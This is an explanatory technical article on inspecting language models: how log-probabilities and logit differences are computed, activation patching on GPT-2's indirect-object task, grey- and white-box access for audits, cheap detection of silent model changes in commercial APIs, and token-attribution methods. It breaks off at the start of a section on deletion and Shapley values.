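# Inspecting a language model with log-probabilities, token attribution, causal tracing and live steering

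## What can be measured and changed in a language model

A language model is a neural network that computes, for a given text, the probability of every token that could come next. Tokens are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A team that has just updated a model may want to know whether the right answers are still as probable as before, and an auditor may want to know which words in a prompt led to a refusal. They can record probabilities, edit the prompt and compare the results, look at the numbers the network computes along the way, or overwrite some of those numbers during the run. Their options depend on how much of the model they can access, and each method supports different conclusions.

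### From prompt to probabilities

Most language models today are transformers, a network design from 2017 that underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer updates by adding its output. A forward pass is one complete run from prompt to output, and activations are the vectors the model computes during that run.

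Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector computed there with the "key" vectors from that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to 1. It uses these weights to sum the "value" vectors from the same positions, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The second part, the feed-forward layer or MLP, handles each position separately, so only attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. The MLP multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

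Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions. With h(ℓ) for the residual stream after layer ℓ:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Unrolled over all layers, the final residual stream equals the embedding plus everything that every attention head and feed-forward layer has added. (The equations leave out normalisation steps, which for a fixed input act roughly as a rescaling.)

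To predict the next token, the model multiplies the residual stream at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one column per vocabulary entry. This gives each possible next token a raw score, called its logit. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of the model's components, and the multiplication is linear, so each logit is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this to split each logit into one contribution per attention head, one per feed-forward layer and one from the embedding. The split measures only direct contributions. A head in layer 2 may also affect the logit by changing the input to a head in layer 9, but that effect is counted as part of layer 9's contribution.

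A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. With a vocabulary of just three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the total is about 171.2 and the result is:

| Token | Logit | e to the logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 148.41 | 0.867 | −0.143 |
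| B | 3 | 20.09 | 0.117 | −2.143 |
| C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.016 | −4.143 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is 0 for a certainty and falls as the token becomes less likely. It also equals the logit minus the logarithm of the total, which is the same for every token. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels this term, so A and B differ by exactly 2 in both columns. This is the logit difference, and a value of 2 means that A is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as B.

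Adding 10 to every logit would change no probability, so a single logit means little by itself and only differences between logits can support conclusions. Anyone who has the log-probabilities of two candidate answers can subtract one from the other to get their logit difference without access to the logits, provided that nothing has rescaled the scores before the softmax.

The model (or rather the software around it) then picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

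### The Mary and John example

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" recurs throughout the literature on these methods. Its natural next token is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used sentences of this form to study how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, predicts the right name. They called the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing word. A simple way to solve it is to list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and give the one that remains.

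The measured quantity is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model gives the right name more probability than the wrong one. It is also unaffected by many irrelevant changes, such as an edit that makes names in general more likely at this position and raises both logits by the same amount.

Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, every name a single token. On these sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right and wrong names, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it ranked the right name higher in 99.3% of cases. Yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, and at those odds very little of the remaining probability can have gone to the wrong name. The logit difference can stay the same even when both names lose probability to a third word,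 so it makes sense to record the probability of the right name as well, as Wang and colleagues did.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task on the same model and gives its accuracy as roughly 80%, with 79.7% in the paper's own run. This figure and the 99.3% could both be correct, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank another word above both. A test that requires "Mary" to be the top choice will therefore always give a score equal to or lower than a test that compares only the two names. Accuracy figures for this task are comparable only if the scoring rule and the set of sentences match.

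GPT-2 small is tiny and old by current standards, and the task is unusually well defined for language. The example is useful because the right answer is known, the score is one number, and changing a single word reverses the expected result.

### Observing, changing the prompt, changing an activation

Suppose someone records activations while GPT-2 small processes many such sentences, and finds that a vector at the second "John" reliably differs depending on whether the name has occurred before. This observation shows that the vector contains the information, but not whether the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

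*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the same problem for refusals. If an activation at some layer predicts very accurately whether a model will refuse a request, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activation and the refusal. For example, if an earlier layer encodes that the request mentions weapons, and that alone leads to the refusal, the later activation could track refusals perfectly without contributing to them. More data of the same sort will not show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same correlation.

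Changing the input is a real experiment. An experimenter can replace the second "John" with "Mary", so that the sentence reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". If the logit difference swings from positive to negative, the change of word caused the swing, because nothing else was altered. This shows that the output depends on which name is repeated. It doesn't show where in the network that dependence arises, because activations throughout the network differ between the two runs. The new word alters the residual stream at its own position from the embedding upwards, and attention heads can carry the difference to every later position.

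To test whether an activation affects the logit difference, an experimenter has to keep the prompt fixed and change the activation directly, for example by overwriting it with the value from a run on another prompt (activation patching). Everything computed before that point stays the same and everything after it is recomputed, so any change in the logit difference comes from the altered activation. Wang and colleagues did this for one attention head at a time, following only the head's direct path to the output at the last position. Most heads made little difference. Overwriting any one of three heads in the later layers caused a large drop in the logit difference. Overwriting either of two others caused a large rise, which means that those two reduce the model's preference for the right answer in the normal run.

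This is why only a change to an internal activation shows that an internal part matters. Even then, the result shows only that altering this part in this way changed this measure on these prompts. Joshi and colleagues stress that such a result does not show that the part is the only mechanism, since another route through the network might produce the same effect. The result also does not show how the part will behave on different kinds of prompts.

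A null result is even weaker evidence. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues disabled the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, and the model still did the task well for every layer except the first. When they disabled all the later layers together, it could no longer do the task. Testing the layers only one at a time would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't need the later ones. They also found "backup" heads, which copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled.

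In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attributed this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. A verb such as "encodes" can mean that a classifier recovered some information, or that the model's answer depends on it. Readers can tell which is meant only by looking at the experiment.

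The university lecture *Interpretability* (Minneker, 2026) ranks evidence on a single scale, with tests of behaviour at the bottom and patching at the top. That order seems right for claims about mechanism. But if the question is whether an updated model still answers correctly, testing its answers is more direct than mapping its attention heads.

### What access each level needs

People with questions about a model often lack the access needed to run the experiments that would answer them. White-box access lets a person read and change a model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its activations. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has this access, provided their hardware can run it. With output-only access, also called black-box access, a person can only send prompts and receive text, sometimes with log-probabilities.

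Those log-probabilities fall between black-box and white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class them as "grey-box" access, together with logits, observation of some internal activations and fine-tuning on custom data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws a similar boundary. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, system prompts and records of tool use, with nothing from inside the model. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" may therefore cover log-probabilities but not logs, or the reverse, so it is safer for the agreement to name exactly what will be provided.

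In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, the step from grey-box to white-box access matters most for causal work, because a white-box evaluator can change activations as well as observe them. A grey-box evaluator can only observe them, so it can find out what is decodable from a layer but cannot test whether the layer affects the model's output.

Outsiders seldom get access to the internals of the leading commercial models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and co-authors, 2024) found that recent audits had relied mainly on queries and outputs. Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* still describes outside access to internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Companies have a reason to be cautious, since even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer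 can instead run white-box tools on an evaluator's behalf through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers.

The methods themselves form six levels:

| Level | What it reads or changes | Kind of evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability probes | Reads the log-probabilities of fixed candidate answers to a fixed prompt, recorded over time | Observation of outputs | Outputs with log-probabilities |
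| Token attribution | Scores each prompt token, by removing or replacing it or by computing gradients | Change of input, or an estimate of one | Outputs with log-probabilities for removal; weights for gradients |
| Activation readings | Reads activations and translates them into likely words, properties or concepts | Observation of internals | Read access to activations; for some methods, weights too |
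| Causal tracing | Overwrites activations at many layers, positions or heads in turn, and reads the change in output | Change of activations | White-box |
| Automated tracing on every change | Repeats a fixed set of causal traces whenever the model or its surroundings change | Change of activations, compared between versions | White-box, for each version under test |
| Live steering | Adds a chosen direction to activations while the model generates text | Change of activations | White-box, on the running model |

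The word "probe" has two meanings here. A log-probability probe is a prompt with a set of answers to score. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover a property, such as the grammatical role of a word, from the model's activations.

Token attribution can be done in two ways, which require different access to the model. The first is to delete a token and measure how much the answer's probability drops, which requires only the model's outputs. The second uses gradients and requires the weights. It runs a backward pass, a computation from the output back through the network, to estimate how the output would respond to a very small change in each embedding, without actually making the change. This estimate can be well off for a change as large as swapping one name for another, but it can be checked by making the swap and measuring the result.

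## Testing a model with log-probabilities on fixed prompts

Log-probability probes, the first of the six levels, can reveal a change in a model before any answer changes from right to wrong. A team sends the model the same prompt each time and compares the log-probabilities of the candidate answers with those it recorded earlier.

### Writing and scoring a probe

Suppose a company uses a language model to check invoices. One prompt reads: "Payment is due on 2 June. Today is 20 June. Is the payment overdue? Answer Yes or No." A partner prompt is identical except that today is 20 May, so the right answer changes from Yes to No. For each prompt, the company records the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", the same logit difference as in the Mary and John example. With invented numbers, the record might look like this:

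| Version | 20 June: Yes minus No | 20 May: Yes minus No | Gap between the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.0 | −2.5 | 5.5 |
| Update A | 4.0 | −1.5 | 5.5 |
| Update B | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

All three versions prefer the right answer on both prompts, so a test that only checks answers would show no difference. Update A raises both values by 1, so the model leans more towards "Yes" whatever the date. Under update B, the date affects the answer much less than before. A company that tested only the June prompt would have mistaken update A for an improvement.

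The comparison works only if the two prompts differ in one respect. Even the order of the words "Yes or No" may favour one answer, so it helps to include several wordings of the question and versions with the order reversed.

Answers of more than one token are harder to score. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, each scored given the prompt and the answer so far:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt, token₁ … tokenᵢ₋₁)

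Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the log-probability that the model writes exactly that answer. Each term is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to score lower. Suppose one candidate is a single token with a log-probability of −2.0, and another has three tokens with −1.8, −0.2 and −0.1. The sums are −2.0 and −2.1, so the short answer scores slightly higher. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −2.0 and −0.7, so the long answer now scores much higher, mostly because its last two tokens are nearly certain once the model has written the first. The average corrects for length, but it isn't the log-probability of any answer, and it favours words whose endings are easy to guess.

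The simplest way to avoid differences in answer length is to pick single-token candidates, as Wang and colleagues did with the names in their prompts. Where that is impossible, a team can compare the same answer across two prompts or two model versions, which keeps the length the same. Comparing versions this way fails if the update changes the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. A leading space also matters, because "Yes" with and without one are usually different tokens with different probabilities.

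People who run the model themselves can get every term of the sum from one forward pass over the prompt and answer. Commercial services typically return log-probabilities only for the generated tokens and a short list of the most likely alternatives at each position. A candidate outside that list has no score, but its log-probability can be no higher than the lowest on the list.

The baseline should include each value from repeated requests as well as the average, because the normal variation determines how large a shift must be to be meaningful. It should also include the exact text sent (with any system prompt), the tokens scored, the model version, the sampling settings, the time of each request and, if known, the hardware and software versions. The candidates' total probability is also worth keeping, because the logit difference may not show that the model has started to answer in another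 form.

### Log-probabilities as a measure of confidence

The probability a model assigns to an answer can be treated as the chance that the answer is right only if the model is calibrated. This means that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct, and likewise for other values.

With two candidate answers and a logit difference of d, the probability of the preferred one, ignoring all other tokens, is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 2 gives 88%. To check calibration, a team needs questions with known answers. It sorts the model's answers into bins by probability, compares the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

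calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average probability_b|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with an average probability of 95% and gets 85 right, and answers another 100 with an average of 60% and gets 58 right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06. With 100 questions per bin, accuracy varies by chance by roughly 4 to 5 percentage points (one standard deviation), so only the 10-point gap is good evidence of overconfidence. The usual correction is to divide the difference d by a constant fitted on such questions, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. If the constant is 2, a difference of 4 gives a probability of 88% instead of 98%.

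Even a careful check applies only to the kind of question and the model version the team tested. Fine-tuning can change the probabilities a model assigns to its answers without changing how often those answers are right.

If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of the final "Yes" depends on that reasoning. After writing "so the payment is overdue", the model will give "Yes" a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Any uncertainty will have shown up earlier in the text.

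Probes can still detect changes in a badly calibrated model, because its log-probabilities stay stable as long as nothing about the model changes.

### Why identical requests return different values

A language model often returns slightly different log-probabilities when it is sent the same prompt twice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks, and the log-probability of each token fluctuated around an average. This variation is separate from the randomness of sampling, which users control with the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, but the text can still differ between runs.

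Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. He showed that graphics processors (GPUs) don't add numbers in an unpredictable order when a language model runs, although many engineers had assumed they did because their parallel parts finish at different times. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results.

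The same prompt can give different results depending on how many requests the server handles together. To save time, a server combines requests from several users into a batch, and its low-level GPU programs, called kernels, split long sums differently for small and large batches. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the results seem to vary for no reason. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and also names SGLang's cache as a cause.

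Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights. He got 80 distinct responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". Small numerical differences change the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but the differences can show up in the log-probabilities at any position.

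To fix this, He wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A transformer needs them for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. With these kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical, but generation was slower. On a smaller model, a test load that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with a better attention kernel. Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimising the kernels, so faster versions may be possible.

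A team that runs its own model with batch-invariant kernels can check whether today's log-probabilities equal yesterday's, and any difference means something has changed. The values may still differ on another type of GPU or with another software version. Customers of a commercial service need a statistical test instead, because they don't control the kernels and the provider may send successive requests to different GPUs.

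### A permutation test for changes

The method that Chauvin and colleagues call logprob tracking uses about the smallest request possible. The prompt is the letter "x", and the response is a single token, returned with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at that position. The user collects N responses at one time and N at another. If a token is missing from one response's list, the lowest log-probability in that list takes its place. For each token i, the user then averages the log-probabilities within each group, giving ā₁(i) and ā₂(i), and computes the mean absolute difference over all n tokens seen:

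S = (1/n) Σᵢ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|

If three tokens average −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14 in the old group and −0.20, −1.90 and −4.30 in the new one, S is (0.06 + 0.24 + 0.16)/3, or about 0.15. Whether that is large depends on the noise. To find out, the user pools all 2N responses, shuffles them, splits them at random into two new groups of N and computes S again. After B such shuffles:

p = (number of shuffles with S at least as large as the original S) / B

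If the model is the same in both periods, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the original S should look like one of the shuffled values. A p-value below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.01, is evidence that the two groups came from different distributions. The test doesn't require the noise to follow a particular distribution.

The smallest possible p depends on the number of responses. With three per group, there are 20 ways to divide the six responses, and swapping the two groups doesn't change S, so p over all possible splits can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1. With five per group, there are 252 splits and the minimum is about 0.008. The test also assumes that responses from the same model are interchangeable. If a team collects the baseline when traffic is low and the comparison when it is high, the difference in batch sizes might alone produce a low p. Spreading both sets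 of requests over similar times of day is safer.

To measure how well the method works, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 variants of each of five open-weight models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some variants for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step, using either full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, or LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. In other variants, they removed a fraction of the weights or added random noise to every weight. They ran the test prompts in batches with unrelated requests to reproduce the noise of a real server.

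Logprob tracking was compared with two other methods, both of which rely on generated text. MMLU-ALG checks accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and MET compares the wording of 50-token responses to 25 prompts. Each method is scored by its AUC, the probability that its test statistic is larger when comparing the original model with an altered one than when comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

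| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and MMLU-ALG overlap considerably, so the overall AUC doesn't show that logprob tracking is more accurate. Its advantage is clearer for small changes. Logprob tracking detected the removal of about one in a thousand of a model's weights, while MMLU-ALG reliably detected the removal of one sixteenth, and MET detected a change only when half were removed.

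All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. For one of the models, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning. The finding that the method can detect a single step therefore applies to full fine-tuning. Many organisations adapt models with LoRA, though usually with far more than one step.

At GPT-4.1 prices, the yearly cost of $0.14 is for one response an hour, with each test using responses collected over many hours. Running a full test of 20 responses every hour would cost about $2.80 a year, based on the number of tokens that Chauvin and colleagues report. The yearly costs of the two rival methods are calculated the same way, so logprob tracking is still over 1,000 times cheaper than either. However, a user who wants a result within the hour has to pay more than $0.14 a year.

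The wording of the prompt made little difference. Among 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, had an AUC about one percentage point higher than the shortest. Fine-tuning and similar changes alter weights throughout the network, so they tend to affect the response to almost any prompt. This makes "x" good for detecting that a model has changed, but the company in the earlier example needs a probe about invoices to find out whether its invoice checks have got worse.

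### Monitoring commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 model endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They compared each 24-response window with the next and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at 7 providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

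Nobody outside the providers knows how many of these suspected changes were real. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of them, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. The thresholds were strict enough to make accidental alarms unlikely, but also to miss many small changes like those in the benchmark, so 37 is best read as a count of large, sudden shifts.

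Of these changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be especially stable, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. About four in five of the monitored endpoints came from companies that mainly host open models, so most of the changes would have been in open models anyway. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes.

The method also has limitations. It looks only at the first token, so it would miss a provider that shortened its answers at busy times by making the end-of-text token more likely later in the answer. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and return stored values, although this might produce inconsistencies elsewhere. Providers can also refuse such short requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies.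 It did not require this for requests made directly to its own interface.

### Detecting changes from the text alone

Many services return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that relies on "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

The formula for two candidates shows why they work. With a logit difference of d and a temperature of T, the probability of the first token is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). At a temperature of 0.01, an exact tie gives 50%. If a small update moves d from 0 to 0.01, the probability rises to 73%, and at 0.05 it is above 99%. If d had started at 1, the same update would have had no visible effect, because the probability was already indistinguishable from 100%. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the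 temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to sampling noise goes to infinity for almost every direction of change in the weights if two or more tokens are tied, and to zero if one token leads.

Exact ties between the most likely tokens are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding and to noise between identical requests. To find ties, a user sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps the prompts that return more than one answer. The user then sends each of these 50 times and records how often each token appears. To check the model later, the user sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the token frequencies with those recorded earlier. A small change to the model usually makes one of the tied tokens appear every time.

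A single prompt isn't enough for this check, because if two tokens are equally likely, three responses will all be the same by chance a quarter of the time, even when nothing has changed. With five independent prompts, this happens on all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, a version of MET at temperature 0, had an AUC of 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. Logprob tracking was still somewhat better than B3IT. The $2.20 covers 15 requests an hour and the $0.14 in the earlier paper covers one, so the cost per request is about the same.

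Chauvin and colleagues tried 1,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. Together AI's public changelog independently confirms one of these changes, since the provider had announced that it would send requests for one Mistral model to a newer one. Two other changes may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

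Border inputs for one model are almost useless for another, so users have to search for new ones when their service switches models. The inputs are also arbitrary text, so an alarm doesn't show how well the model now performs on real tasks.

### Which services return log-probabilities

In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues tried all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities when asked. These included all the available xAI models, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Most providers returned the 20 most likely tokens, while xAI returned 8, and Azure and Fireworks AI returned 5.

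This kind of test is harder to run on models that reason before they answer. In *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main interfaces, OpenAI warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but reports getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. A forum post isn't documentation, and the behaviour may have changed since, but it suggests that log-probabilities may be available only when reasoning is off. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, its newest models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models) reject the setting that turns reasoning off.

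Even if such a model did return log-probabilities, a one-token probe would not work as before, because the model first generates hidden reasoning tokens, which the user pays for. OpenAI warns that a response can reach its token limit before any visible text appears, and it recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. The first visible token would also depend on the reasoning in that run, adding much more noise than rounding does. B3IT failed on two endpoints because the service hid the reasoning, including the model's first token.

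A model may return log-probabilities through one provider but not another, so anyone planning to rely on them should send a trial request to the exact model, provider and interface they intend to use, and repeat it after every version change.

### From a shift to its cause

A significant result means that the distribution of responses has changed, but it doesn't show whether the weights have. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* that it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimising the software that runs it, without changing the model or its weights. Such optimisations can change the order in which numbers are added, and so the log-probabilities. By contrast, the name "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI pointed it to new versions several times between May and August 2026. A customer who watched only the log-probabilities might see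 a shift in either case.

The source of a shift also doesn't reliably indicate how serious it is. Chauvin and colleagues recount that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 made some of Claude's responses worse for weeks before anyone found the cause. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Other shifts are trivial, such as one in the 2025 study where the names of an endpoint's tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser.

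An alarm from a prompt like "x" is best treated as a reason to run more extensive tests. Paired probes on the tasks that matter will show whether the model's answers have shifted, and in which direction. Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time. A team that runs its own model can load the old weights into the new software, and the new weights into the old software, to see which combination reproduces the shift. Customers of a commercial service can't do this and have to ask the provider.

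## Scoring which prompt tokens drove an output

When a probe shows that an answer has shifted, we often want to know which part of the prompt is responsible. Token attribution gives every prompt token a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. For the earlier invoice prompt, which asks on 20 June whether a payment due on 2 June is overdue, we would expect the dates to score high and a word such as "the" to score low.

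The scores depend on which output a team explains, what it puts in place of a missing token, and how it computes the effect. Two teams can get quite different scores from the same model and prompt, so scores are hard to interpret without a description of these choices.

### Choosing the output to explain

The simplest target is the log-probability of one output token, such as "Yes", but some of the resulting scores will have little to do with the payment. For example, the instruction "Answer Yes or No" makes both "Yes" and "No" far more likely. Using the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" as the target removes most of this shared effect, so the scores mainly show which tokens favour one answer over the other.

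*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from". Both "barking" and "crying" are grammatical here, so explaining the difference between their probabilities leaves out the grammar and highlights "dog". The paper also contrasts the masculine "il" with the feminine "la" in an English-to-Italian translation, and finds that the noun "manager" was important for the masculine form.

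For a whole answer, the target is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Many of those tokens would appear in almost any answer, so it is often more useful to use only the few that state the decision, such as a number or a name.

A plain probability is a poor target for methods that use gradients. The slope of a token's probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%, so the scores shrink towards zero when the model is most confident. The raw logit doesn't have this problem, but *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that it misses prompt tokens that work by making competing answers less likely. A logit difference includes that effect, but for only one chosen competitor.

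### Choosing a baseline for a missing token

An attribution score compares the prompt with a baseline, a version that lacks the token, and there is no neutral way to remove a token. Cutting it from the text moves all later tokens forward and may leave a broken sentence, such as "Today is 20." Replacing its embedding with zeros, a padding token or an average embedding keeps the other tokens in place, but the model may never have processed such an input in training. ReAGent, a method from 2024, uses a second language model to suggest plausible replacements. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, warns that the baseline can change the scores dramatically and tells students to justify their choice.

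The best baseline is often a specific alternative, such as "20 May" in place of "20 June" in the invoice prompt, or "Mary" in place of the second "John" in the sentence about the store.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement by averaging over the whole vocabulary. The score of the token at position i is

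Aᵢ = log [ P(answer | prompt) / Σᵥ P(answer | prompt with v at i) × P(v | rest of prompt) ]

A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so finding the probability of v given the text on both sides requires Bayes' rule. That probability is proportional to the probability of v given the earlier tokens, multiplied by the probability of the later prompt tokens given the earlier tokens and v.

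Suppose only "June" or "May" could fill a position, and "Yes" has a probability of 0.95 with "June" and 0.08 with "May". If both months are equally likely given the rest of the prompt, the average probability of "Yes" is 0.515 and the score of "June" is log(0.95/0.515), or 0.61. But if the rest of the prompt makes "June" 99% likely, the average is 0.941 and the score falls to about 0.01, even though replacing "June" with "May" would still lower the probability of "Yes" to 0.08. A score near zero can mean either that a token doesn't matter or that the rest of the prompt already implies it. In Shilpika and colleagues' experiments, tokens with scores near zero were mostly easy to guess from the context.

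With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, the full calculation for a 1,000-token prompt would require 100 million runs. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models, none larger than about 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts, so their results are best read as illustrations.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Let f be the chosen output, such as a logit difference, and xᵢ the embedding of token i. Gradient times input computes

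scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A forward pass gives the output's score, f, and one backward pass gives the gradient of f with respect to every token's embedding. For each token, the software multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching number in the gradient and adds up the products. This sum is a linear estimate of how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. Some tools report only the size of the gradient, often called "saliency", which has no sign and so doesn't show whether the token supported or opposed the output.

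A straight line is a bad approximation where f has levelled off. For example, if f has a single input x and f(x) = 2x − x², moving x from 0 to 1 raises f from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 1 is zero. Gradient times input therefore gives x a score of 0, even though x accounts for the entire output.

Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

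scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, the software picks perhaps 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, it mixes the baseline and actual embeddings in that proportion, runs a forward and a backward pass, and stores the gradients. It then averages the gradients and multiplies them by the difference between the two embeddings. In the example, the slope falls steadily from 2 to 0 along the path and averages 1, so the score is 1, which is the correct value.

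With an exact integral, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, gives a simple check for errors. If the software evaluates the slope in the example at the end of each of 50 equal steps, it gets 0.98 instead of 1 because the number of steps is finite. A larger gap in a real run is a reason to add steps. Passing the check doesn't show that the baseline was sensible, because the scores add up for any baseline. The points along the path don't correspond to real words, so some variants use a path that stays closer to actual word embeddings.

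### Deletion and Shapley values

Deletion measures the effect of a token directly:

scoreᵢ = log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without token i)

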